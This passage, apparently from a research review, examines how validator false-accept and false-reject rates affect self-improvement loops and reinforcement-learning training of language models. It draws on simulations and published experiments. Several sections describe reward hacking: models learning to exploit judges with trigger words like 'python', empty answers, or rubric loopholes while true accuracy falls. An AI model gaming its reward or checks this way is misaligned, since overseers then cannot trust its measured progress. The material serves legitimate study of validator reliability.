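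The base rate can fall sharply within a single loop. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small language models rewrite their own instructions, starting from a single sentence, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the loop never used. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites were improvements. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. With the same error rates, validator B would have a precision of 98% at a base rate of 75%, but only 43% at a base rate of 4%.

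Improvements were also rare in a larger experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent run 700 experiments over two days on how to train a small language model. The agent found 20 changes (2.9%) that shortened training. If 2.9% were the true base rate, about 54% of the changes A accepted and 35% of those B accepted would be good. Together, the 20 changes also made training a larger model 11% faster, so the set was useful as a whole, but this doesn't show that every change was.

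Evaluators should therefore be careful when comparing scores from test sets with different base rates. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from chemistry in which a model becomes worse at recognising both positive and negative cases, yet its accuracy and MCC rise because the share of positive cases has changed. The paper suggests recalculating such scores from the two error rates as if half of the cases were positive. This gives A an MCC of 0.48 and B an MCC of 0.85, whatever share of the test set is positive. These figures are useful for comparing validators, but they do not predict how many accepted changes will be good in a loop where only 5% of proposals are good. That prediction also requires the loop's own base rate. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, similarly advises radiologists to check that a disease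 is as common in a study as among the patients they will treat.

### A simulated credit screen

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a self-improving system for screening credit cases. Each case contains a stake in a company and a possible match, for example with a politically exposed person or a negative news report. The screen flags the case if the match is a relevant type and the stake is at least 25%.

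The supervisor reinterprets the rule partway through a stream of 23,000 cases. Depending on the run, the 25% threshold rises, certain types of match stop counting, or the threshold applies to the effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along a chain of owners. The old screen then flags too many cases, and the loop has to find the repair. Akhtyamov simulated each kind of reinterpretation ten times at each of three levels of severity, for a total of 90 runs.

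The validator tests every proposed change on stored cases, relabelled under the new rule. It accepts the change only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Improvement. The change must significantly reduce the kind of error it targets. Among the n cases where that error is possible, let F be the number that the change fixes and K the number that it breaks. The net improvement is g = (F − K)/n, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero:

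   g − 1.96 × √{[(F + K)/n − g²]/n} > 0

2. No regression. Of all the cases that the incumbent handles correctly, at most 0.5% may become wrong.

One rejected proposal shows why the validator needs the regression condition. The proposal was to stop flagging cases because of formal designations, one of the types of match. Among 4,561 cases that the screen should clear, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9) that easily passed the first condition. But it would also have turned 12.9% of correct decisions (864 of 6,696) into wrong ones, because the screen would have cleared cases that it should flag.

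Akhtyamov compared this validator with one that accepts a change if it makes fewer visible errors on the latest 500 cases. A third validator applied the two conditions but kept the labels from before the reinterpretation. A change counted as harmful if it increased errors on a separate half of the stored cases.

| Validator | Proposed | Accepted | Harmful | Runs ending with over 10% of true cases missed |
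|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions, new labels | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
| Two conditions, old labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

The validator with the old labels was accidentally a reject-all validator. It rejected every proposal, including 470 that were exactly right, because a correct repair looks like a new error under the old interpretation. Like the validator with the new labels, it accepted no harmful changes, but it also accepted no repairs.

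The validator that counted visible errors failed because analysts saw every false alarm but only about one in 20 missed cases. They reviewed every flagged case but audited only 5% of cleared cases. Suppose a change removes 100 false alarms but causes the screen to miss 1,000 more cases that it should flag. The analysts would see 100 fewer false alarms and about 50 more missed cases, so visible errors would fall by about 50 while real errors rose by 900. On average, a change passes this check if it adds fewer than 20 missed cases for every false alarm it removes.

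In the simulation's medium-severity runs where some types of match stopped counting, the loop cut the false-alarm rate from 36.9% to 2.0%, the same as with a perfect repair. But the screen then missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, up from 1.8%, because the loop had largely stopped it from flagging anything. When the ownership threshold rose, the same validator did little damage, because the right repair was to flag fewer cases.

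The stricter validator made the opposite mistake and rejected correct repairs. In the most severe runs with chains of owners, it blocked the right repair in five of the ten runs and rejected the exactly correct version 24 times in all. The average false-alarm rate stayed at 18.1%, compared with 2.1% after a perfect repair. The simulated screen made random mistakes on 2% of cases. Because a large correct repair changed the decision on many cases, enough of these mistakes counted as regressions to exceed the 0.5% limit.

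Raising the limit to 1% let the loop find the right repair in all ten runs. There were no harmful acceptances at either limit, so counting them could not show that one validator was much better than the other. We also can't estimate from this experiment how much protection the stricter limit adds, because there was no harmful change for it to stop.

Finding no harmful changes in 144 is weaker evidence than it looks. As Akhtyamov notes, the validator and the audit used alternate cases from the same stream, labelled by the same rule, so a change that passed on one half was almost certain to pass on the other. Better evidence comes from the cases after the reinterpretation, where the screen missed no more cases than it would have with a perfect repair.

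The simulation contained no language model, and all its data were synthetic. The screen followed a fixed rule with random mistakes, and the proposals were random choices from a short list of edits. The library of replacement checks already contained the right repair, so the study tests whether a validator can recognise a good change, not whether a model could invent one. Akhtyamov also chose the 5% audit rate, and judging by visible errors would be less dangerous in a system that audited more of its cleared cases.

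### When a low FAR should come first

Prioritizing a low FAR makes sense in some loops. Wang and Qi argue that only a false accept can let a worse version replace the incumbent, so a platform should cap the FAR wherever that would be harmful. Some of the harm may be permanent. If a faulty agent issues a refund, restoring its old prompt does not bring the money back. When Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and asked a model to write an undo, none of the three attempts fully restored the agent's earlier behaviour. By contrast, a false reject leaves the system unchanged, and the loop may propose the improvement again.

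A validator can keep its false-accept rate low and lose little when the available improvements are large. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) planted a harmful instruction in the prompts of small language models that solve school mathematics problems, so removing it was the one big improvement to find. A loop that kept every change with a higher score on 40 problems accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were not improvements. A stricter rule, which waits for strong statistical evidence, accepted only the removal of that instruction. Both rules gained 57 percentage points on one model. On the other, the stricter rule gained an average of 74 points and the looser rule 54, but with only five runs per model, that difference may be due to chance.

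A strict rule can lose part of the gain when improvements are smaller. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, removing it was worth about 18 points, and the strict rule gained 14 of them. An even more cautious rule, designed to limit false acceptances over a whole series of changes, missed the original large improvement at its strictest setting. Shawn concludes that a strict rule is the wrong choice if real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

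Hu and Tang found a larger loss when the test set was very small. On TREC, loops that used 16 questions to choose between instructions, and kept any higher-scoring rewrite, gained about 14 points on separate questions. Requiring statistical significance at the 5% level reduced that gain by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for a larger one. Even a rewrite that introduces no new errors has to correct at least five of the 16 answers to reach significance, so most real improvements are rejected.

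How strict the rule should be depends on the proposals as well as the test. For a single decision, Hu and Tang derive the smallest measured gain at which accepting a change is worthwhile on average:

threshold = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The formula assumes that effects and errors are normally distributed and that the errors of different candidates are independent. If the average proposal lowers performance by 3 points, s is 3 points, and e is 6 points, the threshold is 12 points. With four times as many test questions, e falls to 3 points and the threshold falls to 3. If μ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any measured gain is enough to accept a proposal.

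Even this rule did not help over whole runs. With 16 questions, a version calibrated on earlier runs finished 2.1 points behind a rule that accepts any higher score, although the difference could be due to chance. The experiments covered only instructions for small models, so they do not show that strict rules fail in general.

Proposing a rejected improvement again helps only if the validator's errors are random. If A decides independently each time it sees the same good change, the probability that it rejects all of the first five proposals is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. But if A rejects the change because of a fixed property, such as its size or format, proposing it again achieves nothing. The validator in Akhtyamov's simulation compared repairs with the same stored cases every time, which is why it could reject the correct one repeatedly. In those severe runs, the loop made more errors on average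 than it would have if an engineer had installed the repair 2,000 cases late.

A bad change also has more chances to pass if the loop proposes it repeatedly. If A's errors are random, a bad change proposed five times has a 4.9% chance of passing A at least once, about the same as its chance of passing B on a single attempt.

A cap on the FAR therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false rejects. Wang and Qi also require a positive MCC, to exclude validators that always give the same verdict. But a validator with an FAR of 1% and an FRR of 98% still has a positive MCC (0.02), and in the running example it would accept 95 bad changes and only 10 good ones.

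## How do validator errors affect a model trained on its verdicts?

Unlike a validator that approves releases, which gives one verdict per change, a validator that supplies training rewards gives thousands, and each one slightly shifts the model's weights. Mistakes in different directions can largely cancel out, but a mistake that recurs whenever an answer has some property pushes the model the same way every time.

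Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Group-based algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compare each answer's reward, 1 or 0, with those of the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the validator accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

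### Random errors and the sign of J

*Rate or Fate?* works out what happens when the errors are random, so that every good answer has the same chance of rejection and every bad answer the same chance of acceptance. As in the correction for pass rates, let θ be the share of the model's answers that are good and p the share that the validator accepts, so that p = FAR + Jθ. For a large group of answers to one question:

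1. The mean reward is p, and its standard deviation is σ = √[p(1 − p)].
2. A good answer earns 1 − FRR on average, which equals FAR + J. Subtracting p and dividing by σ gives an expected advantage of J(1 − θ)/σ.
3. A bad answer earns FAR on average, so its expected advantage is −Jθ/σ.
4. The difference between the two is J/σ.

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, good answers become more common. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. With small training steps of size η, and all good answers treated as one kind and all bad answers as another, the share of good answers changes at the rate

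η × (J/σ) × θ²(1 − θ)²

In the paper's theoretical model, the size of J therefore affects only how long training takes, not the eventual result, as long as J is positive. The paper estimates that training with a validator whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect one. No validator can help with a question if the model being trained never produces a good answer to it, because θ is then 0 and stays there.

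To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight answers per problem. They randomly changed the verdicts of a test-based validator, ran each setting five times, and measured accuracy on 594 separate problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of them.

| FAR | FRR | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
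| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they do not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have matched the clean one.

### Why false accepts did worse at the same J

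Two of the settings have a J of 0.3, but the model gained 1.4 points less in the one where all the errors were false accepts. That difference is only about eight of the 594 problems. *Rate or Fate?* links it to a formula for late training, in which the share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/t² (t is training time) if there are no false rejects, but only to 1/t if there are some. That formula predicts the opposite result, because the share of bad answers should fall faster when all the errors are false accepts.

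The general formula explains this better, because σ depends on how many answers the validator accepts. The table below gives J/σ for the two settings.

| Share of good answers | FRR 70%, no false accepts | FAR 70%, no false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1.26 |

When good answers are rare, a validator with no false accepts seldom accepts an answer, and its acceptances are reliable, so each one carries a large advantage. When most answers are good, a rejection is more informative, and false rejects do more harm than false accepts. The models in this experiment stayed below 21% accuracy, where false accepts should do more harm, whereas the late-training formula describes a model that is nearly always right.

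These figures assume large groups. The experiment used groups of eight, many of which contain no contrast, and the same calculation at 12.8% then gives about 0.75 and 0.60. The predicted difference is therefore modest, which fits the small difference the researchers observed.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short programming problems. The researchers reversed all the verdicts in a group together, with a set probability. The score, averaged over two late evaluations, was within 1 point of clean training for error rates of 5% to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%, where J is only 0.4. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a loss of more than 1 point is possible. The best score fell from 0.90 to 0.82 at 40% and to 0.60 at 50%.

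Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild kind of error. It flips the sign of every advantage in that group, so with a 10% error rate the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one and keeps the same direction. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers at the same rate gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. J was 0.8 for both kinds of reversal, so the difference must come from how the errors were arranged, although only two runs used individual reversals.

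The prediction that noise only slows training also depends on the training settings. Many algorithms add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Rate or Fate?* shows that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that a lower J leaves more bad answers at that point. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

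Some models even improve when J is zero. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. In either case, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the validator works.

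### When the model can learn to trigger the error

Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors, which depend on a property of the question or answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract lists of three to six decimal numbers. A program can compute the exact answer to these problems, so they could start with a perfect validator, add one kind of error, and measure the model's true accuracy throughout training.

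The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that the models answered correctly after up to 500 training steps. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
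| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false rejects mainly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the formula marker, after which the validator judged their answers correctly. Even a validator that rejected every answer in English, with an initial FRR close to 100%, caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. False rejects can therefore leave accuracy intact while teaching the model strange habits. They can also block learning altogether if the model can't avoid them, for example if the validator rejects every correct answer in one subject.

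Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. When the validator accepted approximate answers, the models soon produced almost no wrong answers that it would reject, and its FAR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Nearly all answers in a group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. The models kept the arithmetic they had already learned, so accuracy plateaued instead of falling.

With "python", accuracy collapsed. The model stopped doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced right answers and instead wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. With "Certainly", it added a polite opening and then did the arithmetic much as before.

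### How common the pattern is, and what comes with it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's answers that contain the pattern, compute each one's advantage using the perfect validator, and average the results. A positive value means answers with the pattern are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions.

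They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-token phrases as the trigger, training one OLMo model for each. Four of these runs show how conditional advantage interacts with the phrase's initial frequency:

| Phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
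| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, whether they were common or rare at first, and accuracy reached a plateau. Among the phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common one did severe harm because the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one disappeared and did little harm.

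*Rate or Fate?* suggests a mathematical reason why the initial share matters. Among answers that earn the same reward, training increasingly favours those that are already common. A rewarded mistake may therefore disappear if correct answers are sufficiently more common at the start. How consistently the validator makes an error also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only half the time, neither model learned to exploit the error, and training worked almost as well as with a perfect validator.

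The initial FAR does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. Egashira and colleagues compared a validator that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with another that accepted wrong answers on only one side. The one-sided validator accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial FAR was lower, but the models trained on it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that accepting errors on only one side steadily pushed the models in that direction, while accepting errors on both sides did not.

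The outcome also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that planted error had no effect. But accepting approximate answers, which caused only a plateau in the two base models, made this model collapse at nearly every tolerance the researchers tried. A validator may therefore be safe for one model and dangerous for another, even if its measured error rates are the same for both.

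Using a perfect validator on every tenth step let the model improve after a delay instead of plateauing, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

The main results held across three random seeds and three training algorithms, and for a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers planted these errors in a single arithmetic task and made most of them perfectly consistent, so the experiments show what systematic errors can do but don't measure how often real validators make them.

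### Errors in real validators

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested the effect of naturally occurring validator errors. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 *MBPP* problems, using either the roughly three original tests per problem or about a hundred generated ones. Both conditions used the same tasks, random seeds and number of steps. Before training, the researcher publicly registered the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points.

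After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward but was 0.20 points worse on separate problems. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the registered limit. Both versions had improved by about 2 points, so the weak original tests could still have reduced the gain by roughly a third. Results were similar for two other small models.

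About half of the programs that the weak tests rewarded but that failed the larger test set were actually wrong. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the problem with the most persistent errors, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same.

These details suggest why the damage was much smaller than in the arithmetic experiments. Writing "python" earned a reward on every question, so the model only had to learn one habit. A wrong program that passes the tests for one *MBPP* problem usually earns nothing on the next. Within a group, right and wrong programs that pass also have the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the wrong ones. However, the study covers only small models and short training, and a stronger model might find a fault that many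 test suites share.

Real model judges have produced the more dangerous kind of error. Huang and colleagues trained models on mathematics using both answer-matching rules and model judges. The rules' false rejects lowered final accuracy, but the model judges were easier to exploit, despite being more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward from one fine-tuned judge began to diverge from true accuracy at around step 450. That judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding, whereas a judge that gave only a verdict was not exploited in the same way.

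The survey also reports a more severe case, in which five of ten runs that used another model judge on mathematics problems collapsed. Most of these collapsed into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the model settled on them within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, so one successful run is poor evidence that a judge is safe.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also found that reward and accuracy diverged when a small judge predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the score reached 0.87. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so a low FRR was not enough on its own. Each result comes from a single run.

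### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator has measured both error rates, the training algorithm can adjust the reward r in the same way that the Rogan–Gladen formula adjusts a pass rate:

corrected reward = (r − FAR) / J

With validator B, an accepted answer then receives a reward of 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12, and a rejected one receives −0.05/0.85 ≈ −0.06. Good answers receive exactly 1 on average and bad answers 0, as they would with a perfect validator.

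The algorithm has to apply the correction after it has compared the answers within a group. The correction subtracts a constant and divides by a positive one, so if it came earlier, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it out. The correction also amplifies random variation when J is small. At a J of 0.1, the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 10.

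Gupta and Joshi describe an alternative, called a forward correction, that needs only the FRR. The loop can estimate the FRR during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second validator. When the planted errors were false rejects tied to an answer's format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real validators, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an answer-matching rule. In another study, correcting for both error rates, measured on labelled examples, raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

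Both methods assume that all good answers are equally likely to be rejected and all bad answers are equally likely to be accepted. Suppose validator B accepts every answer that contains a particular word. Its average FAR may still be 5%, but the correction gives each wrong answer with that word a reward of 1.12, so the incentive to use the word is as strong as before. Nobody has yet tested either correction in training where the model can learn to trigger a false accept.

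The forward correction has failed on a related problem. Researchers replaced the reference answers with the model's most typical wrong answers, so the validator rewarded those mistakes. The correction did not help, even when it used the true error rates. Rechecking the reference answers was the only remedy that worked.

### Precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved disagreement about which property of a validator to favour. By their account, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* advises prioritising precision, while *Rate or Fate?* advises maximising J.

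Neither paper makes a strong case that false accepts are worse than false rejects, or the reverse. *Rate or Fate?* recommends measuring J early, but it also warns that false accepts are especially dangerous. The expanded version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* explicitly declines to say which error is worse in general. Its experiment tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but a false-reject event set every test result in a group to fail and a false-accept event set every one to pass. Either event removes the contrast between answers, so swapping the two rates leaves the signal about correctness unchanged, and the experiment could not show which error is worse.

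For random errors, the formula J/σ partly reconciles the two recommendations. Multiplying it by √[θ(1 − θ)] gives the Matthews correlation (MCC), which combines J with precision and the share of rejected answers that are wrong. When groups are large and two validators judge the same answers, the one with the higher MCC should train the model faster. Validator A's J is less than half of validator B's (0.39 compared with 0.85), but if the model is right 5% of the time, A should train it almost four-fifths as fast as B, because a larger share of the answers A accepts are right.

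In groups of eight, A loses most of that advantage. It accepts so few answers that 79% of groups contain no accepted answer, compared with 46% for B, and the model learns nothing from these groups. A's expected speed is therefore half of B's, close to the ratio of their J values. Whether precision or J is the better guide depends on the group size and on how often the model is right, and neither paper's experiments varied these systematically.

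Evidence from real validators also counts against relying on precision alone. Answer-matching rules are already very precise, but training still improves when a system called TinyV corrects some of their false rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a validator with a precision of only 25% to 39%. It improved training when it adjusted the weight of the model's votes on the right answer, but using it to discard answers did harm.

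Neither measure is enough when the model can learn to trigger an error. The validator that accepted "python" had almost no false accepts for the instruction-tuned model, which never used the word, but it destroyed the accuracy of the two base models. To settle the dispute, an experiment would need to vary the FAR and FRR independently for each answer, at several levels of initial accuracy and several group sizes. It would also need to compare random and learnable false accepts at the same initial rates, and score every validator on the same fixed set of answers so that differences between the trained models do not affect the measured precision.

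## Do the error rates hold when the system being judged changes?

A false-accept rate (FAR) is an average over the bad candidates in one sample. If the system starts making different mistakes, that average can change even though the validator stays the same.

Suppose that 90% of the bad candidates in validator B's loop contain obvious mistakes and the other 10% contain subtle ones. If B accepts 1% of the first group and 41% of the second, its FAR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, as in the running example. If the system learns to avoid obvious mistakes until half of its bad candidates contain subtle ones, B's FAR rises to 21%. With good candidates still at 5% of the total, B's precision falls from 48.6% to 18.4%.

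Selection can speed this up. Of the bad candidates that B accepts, 82% contain subtle mistakes. If the next version of the system imitates the accepted candidates exactly, 82% of its own bad candidates will be subtle, and B's FAR will be 34%. In general, let f be the probability that the validator accepts a particular bad candidate. One round of perfect imitation changes the FAR from the average of f to

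average of f² / average of f

This is always higher than before unless the errors are random, meaning that f is the same for every bad candidate. The arithmetic experiments in the previous section, where one validator's FAR rose to nearly 100%, are an extreme case of such selection.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit for programs that propose changes to themselves. If the proposals can adapt to the check and nothing bounds what the programs do, no check that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement. Hiding the check from the proposer does not remove this limit. With a finite number of proposals, a check can correctly decide whether a change improves a bounded score, but accepted changes can raise that score in every round while the true score falls.

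### Stronger systems and harder problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used each of 15 language models both to write answers and to judge them without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers (its FAR) written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its J for that model would be only 0.17.

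The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes did not simply come from harder problems. The researchers suggest its mistakes were harder to spot because its reasoning was more coherent. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas a strong model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there.

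Harder problems mainly raised the false-reject rate (FRR). In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that validators rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. The validators tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, the validator's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejects. A loop that moves on to harder tasks as it improves may therefore reject more of the correct answers it most needs.

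A more capable validator helped on problems of medium difficulty but much less on hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, which corresponds to a J of 0.30.

These figures compare different models, so they don't show what happens as one model trains. The validators also had no reference answer. A rule that only compares the final answer with a stored one is unaffected by how convincing the reasoning is. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in such validators as a hypothesis.

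### Drift during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rewards from a model judge that checked each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

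With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's rise would have been hard to predict from its audit before training, when it wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria (see the earlier table of audits).

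However, the share of new credits that are wrong is 1 minus their precision, not an FAR, so it also rises when real improvements become rarer, even if the FAR stays constant. The types of mistake barely changed during training, which fits that explanation. For example, the judge often credited an answer that met only one of two requirements. Whether or not the FAR rose, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 on a separate medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

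Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured the FAR directly in a self-improvement loop. A simulated robot arm practised placing objects in a basket, a classifier labelled each attempt a success or failure, and the loop trained the next version on the attempts labelled successes. The classifier's FAR ranged from 0% to 23% across runs in the first generation and from 0% to 100% in the last.

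In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, in which the arm held the object at the edge of the basket and appeared to have succeeded. In three generations of one run, the classifier could no longer recognise the next version's failures after the loop had retrained it on a batch without failures. But retraining was not the main cause of wrong decisions overall, because freezing the classifier from the start changed only 7 of 114 decisions.

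The damage was limited. Over 45 generations, the classifier kept one version that was certainly worse and discarded three that were certainly better. The best of the larger, general-purpose judges the researchers also tried accepted 3% of the edge-of-basket failures, compared with the classifier's 33%, but it recognised only 69% of real successes across the recorded attempts.

### The generation–verification gap

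When a model judges its own answers, training changes both the answers and the validator. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such a model can gain from its own judgement. The paper defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the paper's example, a model writes five answers, three of them right, and accepts three, two of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

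For a validator that accepts or rejects, the gap is its precision minus the base rate. Using the earlier notation, where θ is the share of good candidates and p is the share accepted, this becomes

gap = J × θ(1 − θ) / p

For validator B, the gap is 48.6% − 5% = 43.6 points. If the gap were zero, filtering would achieve nothing, and training on the accepted answers would bring only side effects such as better formatting.

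Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models of various sizes answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers and train on the ones they accepted. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. When the models gave only a verdict, without first writing out their reasoning, the gap disappeared after one round.

This does not prove that the models became worse judges. The filter works on the answers to one question at a time, so θ in the formula applies to each question separately. If a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, θ(1 − θ) is zero and even a perfect validator cannot help. After training, the models' answers were less varied, and a model was more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to find a right answer in many attempts. The gap can therefore close because the validator can no longer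 tell good answers from bad ones, or because the answers to each question are all correct or all incorrect. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator has to measure J as well as the gap.

The researchers also kept the validator fixed and varied the model that wrote the answers. With Qwen-2 7B as the validator, the gap was 13.4 points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 11.8 for one with 1.5 billion, 4.7 for Qwen-2 7B itself and 1.0 for a model with 72 billion. The gap shrank partly because a model that is usually right leaves fewer wrong answers to filter out. On factual questions the gap was below 1 point for every size tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

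### Judging one's own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which model wrote the answer being judged in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of tasks, and its main measure was again precision minus the writer's accuracy.

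The gain was usually largest when a model judged another family's answers, and smallest when it judged its own. Models that were better at solving problems had a higher FAR on their own and their family's answers, but a slightly lower one on other families' answers. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It made Qwen3 models 35.4% more accurate as solvers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

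One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while writing. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining mistakes may be ones the model cannot detect, so asking it to check again achieves little.

Different models also accepted each other's mistakes more often when their answers were more alike. This is a correlation, and similar models may share other properties that explain it. But if a self-improvement loop trains a model on answers that the validator accepts, the model may become more similar to the validator, and the validator's FAR may rise.

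The risk is greater when the reward has no outside source. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model's most common answer to each question served as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the reward kept rising.

### Training a validator to catch its own model's errors

Training can reduce this weakness. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) studied a loop in which Qwen3-8B writes a solution, judges it, and revises it for up to 20 rounds. Without further training, the judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

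Their remedy uses the fact that finding a mistake is easier with a correct solution at hand:

1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. A copy of the model sees this attempt beside a reference solution and writes a critique and a verdict.
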